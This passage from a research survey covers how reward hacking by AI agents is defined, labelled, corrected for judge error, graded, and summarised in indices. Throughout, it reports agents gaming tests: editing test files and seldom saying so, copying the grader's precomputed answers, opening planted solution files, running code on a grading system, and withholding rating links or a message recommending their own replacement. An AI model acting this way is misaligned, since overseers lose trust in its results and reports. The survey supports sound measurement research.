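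Definitions also differ in whether they depend on the agent's actions or on the result. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with defective checkers. Most of the checkers rejected valid answers, and some contained wrong reference data, so an agent with a correct program could still fail. Under Gomez's *act-based* definition, hard-coding an answer or changing a test file is reward hacking, whatever the result. An *outcome-based* definition counts an episode only if a wrong solution passes. The table applies both definitions to the 95 episodes in which an agent changed a test file, and adds a case where the agent left the tests alone.

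| What happened | Episodes | Act-based label | Outcome-based label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changed a test file and submitted a correct solution | 70 | exploit | no exploit |
| Agent changed a test file and a wrong solution passed | 10 | exploit | exploit |
| Agent changed a test file, but the wrong solution did not pass or nobody could settle the case | 15 | exploit | no exploit, or undecided |
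| Agent left the tests alone and an honest mistake passed | – | no exploit | exploit |

Without countermeasures, the act-based rate was 23.6% (85 of 360 episodes). It drops to 15.3% if the 30 episodes where the agent changed a test file but solved the problem correctly are not counted as exploits. This affects Gemini 3.1 Pro most, which changed test files in 61 episodes and submitted a correct solution in 37 of them. Its rate over all four main test conditions falls from 37.2% to 16.7%.

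Gomez tested a remedy that combined a written policy against reward hacking with a tool for reporting defects. It cut the act-based rate to 5.3%, or to 3.6% when correct solutions are excluded. The rate fell by about three quarters under both definitions, so the choice of definition affects the measured size of the original problem but not the case for the remedy.

Gomez preferred the act-based definition partly because researchers can choose it before they see any results and apply it without deciding which solutions are correct. The edit can also be harmful even when the solution is correct. Agents mentioned the change in their submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 episodes, so a user would usually not have known that the tests were different.

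An outcome-based definition also wrongly counts honest mistakes as exploits. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 7.8% of all patches on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, count as correct although they fail the developers' own tests. This figure shows that the benchmark's tests are weak, but not whether any agent took advantage of them.

Researchers can label each episode separately for correctness and for exploits, so they don't have to choose between the two. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) does this. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It found a file of the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. Thaman recorded the run as both correct and an exploit.

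### Labelling by rules and by planted exploits

Thaman's agents carry out multi-step work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The system records every command and every file that an agent reads or writes, and a program applies fixed rules to the record. The rules cover six kinds of exploit:

- using leaked answers
- tampering with the evaluation
- skipping required steps
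- exploiting the way the grader reads outputs
- tailoring work to the visible checks
- disrupting the grading

The same record always gets the same labels. Among 13 models released up to late 2025, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The 95% confidence interval for R1-Zero is 10.0% to 18.5%, and the two 0% results are compatible with true rates of up to 1.3%.

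Fixed rules can miss an exploit that nobody foresaw. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, all borderline cases in which the agent had listed a directory without using what it saw. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but a sample that small can't rule out a much higher exploit rate. If 5% of unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 8% of the time, and the average rate across models would be almost 11% instead of the reported 6.5%. The rates for single types of task also need caution, because DeepSeek-V3's rates of between 0.4% and 0.8% on all four types don't fit the design as Thaman describes it. Each type supplies fewer than 100 observations per model, so one exploit would already give a rate above 1%.

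Researchers can remove doubt about whether an exploit happened by planting it themselves. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a mock file system to 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship. They planted four kinds of exploit there: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's private instructions, and a file through which the agent could send text to its opponent. The exact actions that trigger each exploit are known in advance, so a program can label them without any judgement.

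The meaning of a triggered exploit is less clear. The program flags an agent for opening the solution file, even if it was only looking around, and the standard instructions did not forbid opening it. Roth and colleagues concede that they cannot always tell cheating from curiosity, but they give two reasons to suspect cheating. Some models described the move as a cheat or a hack in their reasoning, and a model that had used an exploit once almost always used it again in later games. Models also still used the exploits, though less often, after the researchers explicitly forbade hacking.

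Planted exploits cover only the ways of cheating that the researchers thought of. Roth and colleagues also report a *hack-free win rate*, the share of games won among those in which the model used no exploit, to measure honest skill. Most models hack more when a game is harder, so the games without hacks may be the easier ones, which would inflate this rate for the models that hack most.

Some exploits cannot be identified from a single episode. In one of the eight environments that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model handles customer complaints and is supposed to end each conversation with a link for rating its service. If it leaves out the link after talking to an angry customer, the omission could be an attempt to avoid a bad rating or an ordinary mistake. The researchers therefore take the share of angry customers who did not get the link, subtract the share of friendly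 customers who did not get it, and record any negative result as 0. They use the same method for an email assistant that may hide a message recommending its replacement.

This method doesn't label individual conversations, so they can't be graded. Recording negative results as 0 also pushes the rate up. If a model forgets the link half the time regardless of the customer, chance alone would produce an average measured rate of almost 3% with 100 conversations of each kind.

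### Labelling by experts and by model judges

When exploits are too varied for rules to catch, people can read or watch the episodes. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) trained agents with five algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, and grid worlds. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

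The experts found hacking in 21.3% of these episodes. The rate was 28.7% in Atari games and 16.2% in MuJoCo. Shihab and colleagues built three of the 15 environments to provoke hacking, so the overall rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary agents hack.

Expert labels were too expensive for the other 13,091 episodes, so Shihab and colleagues ran six automatic detectors on them and counted an episode as hacking if at least three agreed. The hacking rate over all 15,247 episodes was 23.7%, and the patterns across environments and algorithms were similar to those in the expert-labelled episodes. This similarity only weakly confirms the experts' findings, because the researchers had tuned the detectors on the experts' labels. They warn that the detectors' labels are circular, since nobody can test a detector against labels it helped produce, so they report the detectors' accuracy only on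 the expert-labelled episodes. There, 78.4% of flagged episodes were real cases, and the detectors caught 81.7% of all real cases.

For language-model agents, the usual substitute for an expert judge is another language model. *Incident-Arena* tests whether agents can repair faults in running software services, using 20 tasks, ten models and 3,000 trials. Fu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the trials and give each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. They compared its scores with those of three other judges on the 2,272 trials that all four had scored.

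| Judge | Trials with any flag | Trials flagged as exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.12 to 0.67, compared with 0.847 for the experts. The judges disagreed mostly about the threshold for counting a trial as an exploit. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ranked the trials in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.85, but their kappa was only 0.20. A single judge may therefore be good enough for comparing models, but rates from different judges are not comparable. The experiment does not show which judge is right.

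Claude Opus 5.5 also refused to score 696 of the 3,000 trials, and the comparison leaves out every trial that any judge refused. If the judges tended to refuse trials that looked like attacks, the comparison lacks some of the most serious cases.

A judge can miss an exploit that doesn't appear in the material it is given. Gomez used a model to judge the submitted program, but the program doesn't show whether test files were changed, so Gomez added a mechanical check for changes to those files during the episode. Judges that rely on an agent's written reasoning can also miss exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, among models with visible reasoning, 28% of the episodes with an exploit contained no explicit rationale for it.

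### Correcting a rate for judge error

Let $p$ be the true exploit rate, $c$ the share of exploits that the judge catches, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of honest episodes that it wrongly flags. The apparent rate is then

$$a = pc + (1-p)f.$$

Suppose 2% of episodes contain an exploit, and the judge catches 80% of exploits with a false-alarm rate of 3%. In 1,000 episodes, it flags 16 of the 20 that contain exploits and about 29 of the 980 that don't. Only about a third of these 45 flags are correct. The apparent exploit rate is about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate, even though the judge missed a fifth of the exploits.

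If the designers know $c$ and $f$, they can recover the true rate by solving for $p$:

$$p = \frac{a-f}{c-f} = \frac{0.0454-0.03}{0.80-0.03} = 0.02.$$

When exploits are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the designers believed that this rate was 2%, they would calculate a true exploit rate of 3.3%, and if they believed it was 4%, they would get 0.7%. Judge error also makes models look more alike. A model with a true rate of 4% would have an apparent rate of 6.1%, which is only a third higher than the 4.5% apparent rate of a model with a true rate of 2%.

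A judge's accuracy in one setting may not carry over to another. Shihab and colleagues' figures for their detectors imply a false-alarm rate of about 6%. That rate does little harm when a fifth of episodes contain hacking, but if only 2% did, the same detectors would flag 7.6% of episodes, and almost four in five of those flags would be wrong.

Human review of the flagged episodes is a more robust remedy. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported from a transcript-review tool. In the example, reviewing the 45 flagged episodes would leave the 16 real exploits, and dividing 1.6% by 0.8, the share of real exploits that get flagged, gives the true rate of 2%. NIST did not estimate how many cases its tool had missed, and presents its figures as detections, not true rates.

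AISI estimated how often its monitor misses cheating, using cases that people had found by hand. This estimate may be too low, since the cases people find are probably easier to detect. AISI also describes its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds, which assumes few false alarms, and it revised the monitor several times to reduce them. False alarms can push the measured rate above the true rate, as in the example, where the apparent rate is 4.5% and the true rate is 2%.

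### Grading the exploits

A count treats a glance at a forbidden file the same as an attack on the grader. Fu and colleagues separate such cases with three tiers:

| Tier | Condition | Typical conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Suspicion of at least 0.3 | Looking for solution files and other questionable acts, most of which did not affect the result |
| Exploit | Suspicion of at least 0.85 | A plan to pass the checks without the intended repair, such as a temporary recovery in place of a lasting one |
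| Successful exploit | Exploit tier, and the trial also won the award | The same conduct, and the agent got credit for it |

The award is the benchmark's own pass mark, which depends on automatic checks, not the judge. Every successful exploit is also an exploit, and every exploit is also an attempt, so adding the three tiers together would count some trials two or three times.

These tiers reflect how suspicious the judge was and whether the agent succeeded, but not how much harm the agent did. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 managed to run its own code on the grading system instead of completing its task. Under these tiers, this would rank no higher than a temporary repair that passed the checks. The thresholds also depend on the judge. Two of the four judges put no trials in the exploit tier, so with either of them the rate of successful exploits would have been zero.

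Shihab and colleagues grade hacking as low, medium, high or critical. Of the roughly 460 cases in the expert-labelled episodes, 82% were low or medium and fewer than 4% were critical. That is at most 18 critical cases, or less than 1% of all labelled episodes, which is too few to compare how often different algorithms produce them.

The type of exploit partly determines its grade. Tampering with the reward can only be graded high or critical, while systematic deviation from the intended behaviour can only be graded low or medium. An agent that tampered with a reward but did no damage would therefore get a more severe grade than one that ignored its task for the whole episode. The main text doesn't define the four grades, so another team could not apply them in the same way.

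In any grading scheme, the number of cases in each grade is more informative than the average grade, which can hide a few grave cases. The harm from exploits can also change while their rate stays the same. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find cheating methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work. To track harm, a grade would have to record what the agent accessed or altered, separately from how sure the judge was.

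### How the test itself changes the rate

An agent cannot use an exploit it doesn't find. Roth and colleagues had five models play Wordle with the solution in a file, hidden at six levels of difficulty, in 30 runs per model and level. At the easiest level the instructions said where the file was, and at the hardest the file was encrypted in a crowded directory. Exploit rates fell as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, used the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at the others, so a test with only a well-hidden file would have found no exploits by either model.

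Making the task itself harder, by contrast, tends to increase hacking. Most models in the same study hacked more when they had fewer guesses in Wordle or more disks to move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Thaman also made the tasks harder while leaving the available exploits unchanged, and the hacking rate rose for all 13 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%, though a rise that small in a single model could be chance. Stricter checks and less access to files cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed.

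The hack rate also depends on whether it is measured per game or per run. For their main comparison of 12 models, Roth and colleagues had each agent play three games in a row and counted the run as a hack if the agent used an exploit in any of them. If an agent had a 10% chance of using an exploit in each game, independently of the other games, about 27% of runs would count as hacks.

Comparisons between models are most informative when the models take the same test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each a model and a version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The further training raised the average exploit rate in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. The average increase was 301% in the coding environments and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness to exploit,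 since the earlier models often didn't get far enough in the more complicated environments to exploit anything. Raising the reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models compared had higher exploit rates at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

Thaman found a much larger effect in a similar comparison, with rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured a rise of 56% from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, a different model trained from the same base. A single model's rate also varies widely between benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 55.6% of Gomez's episodes with defective checkers and no countermeasures, but averaged 20.2% in Roth and colleagues' games, with rates from 7.2% for hidden solutions to 34.3% for the opponent's instructions.

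For current models, the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates of cheating across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

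Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* points out that a model's standing can vary widely between kinds of tests.

Cawley quotes Gray Swan's view that the target rate is very close to 0%, because agents have many chances to cheat each day in ordinary work. An agent with 100 chances a day like those in the tests would cheat on most days, even at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate.

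Labelling errors as large as those in the worked example could not explain the tracker's wide range of rates. The lowest rate, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also means that the judge probably wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of that model's honest runs, since a judge that wrongly flagged 3% would have reported a rate of about 3% even for a model that never cheated. The 0.8% rate does not limit how many exploits the judge could have missed.

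## Choosing an index by the properties it should have

Distances, drop heights, gaps and exploit rates can disagree about the same system, so anyone who wants a single number has to decide what it must be able to do. Researchers have not agreed on a list of requirements. Gleave and colleagues drew up one for reward distances. They want a distance to be a pseudometric, to ignore rescaling and shaping, to be cheap to approximate, to depend little on the coverage distribution, and to predict how well trained policies do. Other authors state further requirements or rely on them when they criticise a measure. Put together, these suggest that an index should:

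- be zero exactly when optimising the proxy does no harm
- stay the same when someone rescales or shapes a reward
- rise whenever the true loss rises
- have a zero and a unit that mean something
- respond to rare, grave failures
- separate a bad proxy from bad training
- allow comparisons across tasks
- need only data that designers can afford

Several published measures have names that suggest a general index of severity. Karwowski and colleagues use "quantitative Goodharting score" to mean drop height and its four alternatives. *IR³* (2026) defines a "hacking index", which scores each feature of a reward model by how much it contributes to the reward of known hacked responses. This helps to find the faulty part of a proxy but doesn't measure the overall gap. The Goodhart divergence metric, Goodhart gap, pedagogical severity and distortion index each lack at least one of the eight properties.

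### Zero exactly when optimising the proxy does no harm

Take the robot that cleans one room a day, with a true reward of 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. Two proxies each swap the values of two rooms:

| Proxy reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Pearson distance | Room that a fully trained robot cleans | Share of the attainable range lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | kitchen | 0% |
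| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | bedroom | 50% |

The distances are equal, although full training on the first proxy does no harm. Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically, which is a stricter condition than the proxy doing no harm. If the owner didn't care which room the robot cleaned, no proxy could do any harm, yet every proxy that rewarded cleaning one room more than another would have a positive distance from the true reward. The stricter condition is useful when training may stop early, because the first proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and a half-trained robot could act on that ranking.

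Drop height errs in the other direction. If training ends at checkpoint 3, the household robot in the running example has a drop height of zero, even though further training on the same proxy would do harm.

The *Goodhart divergence metric* of Sahoo and Shenk is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a sliding window of recent outputs. They expect a value near 1 for a healthy proxy and a value near or below 0 for a failing one. If a model answers every question correctly, its true reward never varies and the correlation is undefined. In their experiment with legal questions, the metric stayed near 0 and ended at −0.02, which correctly indicated that the gains in proxy reward were unrelated to correct answers. But the correlation doesn't measure how much true reward the model lost.

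### Unchanged by rescaling or shaping

*Pessimism's Paradox* removes units by dividing each reward by its value at the start of training. Its *Goodhart gap* at step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{G}(t) = \frac{\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{\bar r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\text{true}}(0)| + \varepsilon},$$

where each $\bar r$ is an average over a batch and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division makes the gap independent of the proxy's unit but not of its zero point. This is a serious fault here, because the proxy is a reward model fitted to preferences between answers. Fitting uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score gives an equally good reward model.

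Suppose the average proxy score rises from 0.5 to 1.5 while accuracy rises from 40% to 44%. The normalised values are 3 and 1.1, and the gap is 1.9. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the model or its answers, but the proxy now rises from 10.5 to 11.5, its normalised value is about 1.095, and the gap is slightly below zero.

Dividing by a starting value also fails if that value is close to zero. In one of the study's three training runs, the gap reached about −3,000,000, probably because the first evaluation found no correct answers. The formula then divides later accuracy by $\varepsilon$, which is about 0.00000012, so an accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. The researchers interpret negative gaps as the proxy overestimating true performance, but under their formula a negative gap means that the normalised proxy is below the normalised true reward.

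### Rising whenever the true loss rises

To sum up a whole run, the same study adds up the positive part of the gap:

$$\text{AUGC} = \int_0^T \max(\mathcal{G}(t), 0)\,dt.$$

The three runs scored 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8. The run whose gap swung to −3,000,000 scored lowest because negative gaps count as zero. The researchers treat the area as cumulative damage, but like the signed gap, it can grow while the true reward is improving. A constant positive gap also gives twice the area if the run lasts twice as long.

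Exploit rates can also diverge from the loss. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on very long software tasks in 1,300 runs. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted a clear bypass of the checks. None of the runs with a clear bypass earned any reward, because the benchmark's defences caught all 132 bypasses that the audit identified. Without those defences, the exploit rate could stay at 10.2% while the loss grew, because broken software could pass the tests and earn reward.

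A cap can also stop an index from rising. *The Compliance Paradox* (2026) studies automatic grading of students' code, where a manipulated submission can get a higher grade than it deserves. Its *pedagogical severity* compares the grade given, $y_{\text{adv}}$, with the grade deserved, $y_{\text{true}}$:

$$S = \min\big(100,\ (y_{\text{adv}} - y_{\text{true}})(1 + 2\,I)\big).$$

Here $I$ is 1 if work that deserved to fail got a pass (a mark of at least 50), and 0 otherwise. A false pass therefore has three times the weight of an ordinary error of the same size. Work that deserves 50 and gets 60 has a severity of 10, while work that deserves 45 and gets 55 has a severity of 30. This is a reasonable way to build a value judgement into an index, and readers can easily see the judgement and dispute it. But because severity is capped at 100, work that deserves 16 and gets 50 has the same severity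 as worthless work that gets full marks.

### A zero and a unit that mean something

An index value is easy to misread without a reference point, even for the people who define the index. Pedagogical severity uses the passing mark, a threshold that a teacher would recognise. For a trained policy, values such as the return with no agent can serve the same purpose.

The *distortion index* is an example. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that a system divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work. The designer gives quality $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the proxy gives it a weight $r_i$ if it measures that quality at all. The index for each quality is

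$$D_i = \lambda\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda),$$

with $r_i = 0$ for unmeasured qualities. The number $\lambda$ is the degree to which the proxy, and not the designer's own objective, drives the system. Wang and Huang state that if the qualities are equally easy to produce, a value above 1 for a measured quality means that the system puts too much effort into it.

A quality with an index above 1 can still get too little effort. Suppose a robot's owner gives equal weight to tidiness, dust removal and care with fragile objects. The proxy gives tidiness a weight of 1.1 and dust removal a weight of 10, and it ignores fragile objects. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three indices are 1.05, 5.5 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the best division is a third each, but the robot spends about 96% of its effort on dust, 3.5% on tidiness and less than 1% on care.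 Tidiness therefore gets about a tenth of the effort it should, despite its index of 1.05. Because total effort is limited, each quality's share depends on how its index compares with the others, not on whether it exceeds 1.

### Responsive to rare, grave failures

The tail of the error distribution can matter more than the average error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when that tail is long.

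Economists met a similar problem in measuring poverty, because a count of poor people doesn't change when the poorest become poorer still. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published a family of measures in 1984 that can register such a change. For a policy tested in $N$ episodes, the corresponding formula is

$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i^{\,\alpha}.$$

The loss $\ell_i$ is the amount by which the true return in episode $i$ falls short of a reference value, divided by the largest possible shortfall. Episodes without a shortfall add nothing. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives the share of episodes with a loss. With $\alpha = 1$ it gives the mean loss, and with $\alpha = 2$ the mean squared loss, which gives extra weight to large losses. The table applies the formula to two invented policies.

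| Measure | 100 episodes that each lose 0.1 | 90 episodes that lose nothing and 10 that lose 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with a loss | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Mean loss | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared loss | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The mean loss is the same for both policies. The share of episodes with a loss is ten times higher for the first policy, and the mean squared loss is ten times higher for the second.

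Using these poverty measures for reward hacking is only an analogy. In poverty measurement, the shortfalls belong to different people, and one person's high income doesn't relieve another's hardship. A robot's owner experiences all of its good and bad days, and may accept some bad ones in exchange for many good ones. The formula gives no credit for good days, so even a helpful robot with some bad days has a positive score, and designers should calculate the reference policy's score for comparison. Squaring the losses also implies that one loss of 1.0 is as bad as a hundred losses of 0.1. The ability to break a score down by group does transfer well. The score for a mixed set of tasks is the average of the scores for each type of task, weighted by the number of episodes, so designers can see which type contributes most.

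*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean loss in some worst fraction of cases. For the worst 10% of episodes, it is 0.1 for the first policy and 1.0 for the second. This is easier to explain to a buyer than a squared loss, but the result depends on the fraction chosen. A third policy might lose everything in one episode out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. Its mean loss in the worst 10% is only 0.01, so it looks safer than the first policy, which loses 0.1 every time. Mean squared loss ranks the two in the same order. For the worst 0.1% of episodes, however, the third policy's CVaR is 1.0. The designers therefore have to decide in advance how rare a disaster the index should reflect.

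These differences can change a decision. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded the harm done by tool-using AI agents under attack, rather than only counting successful attacks. One defence lowered the attack success rate but made the worst outcomes worse. Another seemed to stop every attack but didn't, because the test counted an attack as successful only if the agent sent an email to the attacker's target, and agents could reach the same goal with a different tool.

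### Separating a bad proxy from bad training

The household robot's regret is 10 at checkpoint 3 and 34 at checkpoint 5, although the proxy is the same. If one team stopped training early and another trained to the end, comparing their regrets could make the better proxy look worse. Reward distances avoid this problem, but regret needs a control run. An exploit rate partly avoids it, since an agent that fails at its task without exploiting the proxy doesn't raise the rate. However, the rate may also be low because the agent isn't capable enough to find the exploits.

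### Comparable across tasks

Wahi warns against comparing signed gaps from unrelated benchmarks without first calibrating their scales. Min-max normalisation puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1, but a loss of 0.1 could mean a dusty shelf in one task and a blackout in another.

An exploit rate has no units to calibrate, but it can combine different kinds of behavior. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes exploiting a learned reward, exploiting tests, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. It argues that these "should not be pooled into one rate". Suppose one coding model writes answers to the visible tests into its program in 9% of episodes and tampers with the grader in 1%, while another has the two rates reversed. Both have an exploit rate of 10%, but the second is a much greater danger to the systems it works on. The survey also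 recommends that anyone who quotes a ratio between two models' rates give the absolute rates and describe the tasks.

### Estimable from affordable data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain that researchers had often observed over-optimisation in language models but had not measured it carefully, because human preference data is expensive. They replaced people with a fixed reward model, so the "true" reward was inexpensive to compute.

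When the true reward takes a lot of effort to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest querying it a limited number of times and fitting a stand-in. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is 0.10 from the stand-in, the candidate is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Designers can then test any number of candidates without further queries, but they first have to establish that the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward. Comparisons based on a person's rankings take even less effort, but Muslimani and colleagues warn that their coefficient may mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

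Rare failures take many episodes to measure under any index. If one episode in 1,000 ends in disaster, a test of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the mean squared loss and CVaR would both be zero. The designers would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

### The main indices compared

The ratings below involve some judgement. Regret and drop height are on the min-max scale, and the signed gap is the raw difference between the two returns.

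| Index | Zero only if harmless, and always then | Ignores scale and shaping | Rises with true loss | Clear zero and unit | Responds to rare, grave failures | Separates proxy from training | Comparable across tasks | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARC distance | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
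| Drop height | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Signed gap | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Regret | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Loss compared with no agent | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Exploit rate | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Mean squared loss | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
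| CVaR | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |

No index can have all eight properties. An index that depends only on the two rewards and the environment has the same value at every checkpoint, so it can't rise as further training increases the loss. An index that rises with the loss depends on the training as well as the proxy.

An index that gives extra weight to grave failures also can't always follow the average loss. If the policy with ten total losses in 100 episodes instead lost 0.2 in every episode, its mean loss would double from 0.10 to 0.20, but its mean squared loss would fall from 0.10 to 0.04 and its CVaR for the worst 10% would fall from 1.0 to 0.2. Whether that change is an improvement depends on what the losses represent. Most people would accept it if a loss of 1.0 meant a death and 0.2 meant a delay.

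Making an index comparable across tasks conflicts with keeping its unit clear. "The home is 4 points worse off than with no robot" has a definite meaning for this owner, but nobody can compare it with a score in a racing game. Dividing each score by its attainable range makes the numbers comparable but loses that meaning.

### Which index suits which decision

When designers choose a reward, they have no trained policy yet, so they need to compare the rewards themselves. A STARC distance suits a simulator in which someone has written down the true reward. If the only standard is an expert's opinion, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is more practical, as long as the expert also ranks some episodes that show known exploits. For a proxy with many components, the ratio $r_i/w_i$ from Wang and Huang gives a useful list of the qualities most at risk of neglect. This ratio ranks the qualities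 in the same order as the distortion index but doesn't require an estimate of $\lambda$, which would involve observing the system with and without evaluation.

Designers can decide when to stop training by tracking how far true return has fallen from the best checkpoint so far, which is the drop height up to that moment. This measure detects harm only after it has begun. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested an earlier warning, a score from probing the model directly for signs that it has learned to exploit the proxy. Some checkpoints hacked in fewer than 5% of cases but had a high warning score, and they were forecast to reach a hack rate of 37% later in training. For checkpoints that already hacked in 15–30% of cases but had a low score, the later rate was 25%. A designer who continued training from the checkpoint with the lowest current hack rate could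 therefore end up with more hacking.

Deployment decisions concern harm, so the loss compared with having no agent should come first, together with CVaR at a tail fraction suited to the expected number of runs. An agent that will run a million times needs a much smaller fraction than one that will run a hundred times. If nobody can put a value on the true return, designers can grade the agent's actions instead. The scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* uses logs that benchmarks already produce, and its simplest form needs no further model calls.

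Exploit rates are the most practical index for comparing models, as long as the models take the same tests under the same judge and each kind of exploit has its own rate. Whether to count attempts or successes should depend on the purpose. In *SWE-Marathon*, the rate of attempts (13.8%) better indicates what the agents would do against weaker defences, while the rate of successes (zero) applies only to a buyer whose defences are as good as the benchmark's.

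## Results in simulated control tasks

Simulated control tasks give the cleanest evidence of how much true return an agent loses by optimizing a plausible proxy, because researchers can measure both returns almost exactly and do a control run on the true reward. The proxies in this section are ones a designer might choose, unlike the random rewards of Karwowski and colleagues. The studies also measure returns, whereas Shihab and colleagues counted exploits in Atari and MuJoCo. However, the researchers decide which reward counts as true, and two of these studies made opposite choices for the same simulated patient.

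### Nine proxies and four sudden falls

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. The proxies have three kinds of flaw. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. A proxy with the wrong *ontology* uses a different quantity that seems to capture the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong *scope* measures only part of the area that matters.

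| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighted | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for illness too small | Misweighted | No | – |
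| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighted | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontology | No | – |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontology | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four proxies with the wrong ontology, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern.

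Pan and colleagues mainly used the size of the agent's neural network as their measure of optimisation pressure, varying it by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger agents usually earned more proxy reward and, in the five cases, less true reward. In four of these, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. The researchers call this a *phase transition*. Drop height does not distinguish a sudden fall from a gradual one, but a sudden fall is harder to predict from the results of smaller agents.

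The count of five depends on which variable the researchers changed. When they varied training time instead of size, the true reward also rose at first and then fell under the Riverraid proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight, which the table lists as harmless.

### The traffic task in detail

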